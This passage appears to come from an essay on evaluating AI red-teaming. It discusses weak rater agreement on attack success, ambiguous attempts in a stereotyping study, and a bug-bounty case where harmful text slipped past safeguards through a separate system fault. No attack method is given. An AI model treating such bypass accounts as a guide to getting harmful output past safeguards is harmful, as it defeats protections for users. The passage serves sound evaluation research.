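Repetition doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as a failure. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to rate the success of 1,000 attacks. Agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 14 of 82 attempts to draw out harmful responses were too ambiguous to classify.

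Sometimes a red-teamer finds a real failure but explains it wrongly. One participant in Anthropic's bug bounty seemed to have found a general way past the safeguards. An investigation found that the safeguards had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a fault elsewhere in the system had let some of it through. Identifying that fault takes technical knowledge, and good resolution would at most have prompted the participant to look further.

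An email test is a poor way to measure any of this, because people who know when to doubt a verdict on an email may not know when to doubt a model's answer about chemistry. An employer could build a more relevant test from its own records by asking candidates which of forty past reports turned out to be real and how sure they are of each answer. The employer would have to leave out reports on which its experts disagree.
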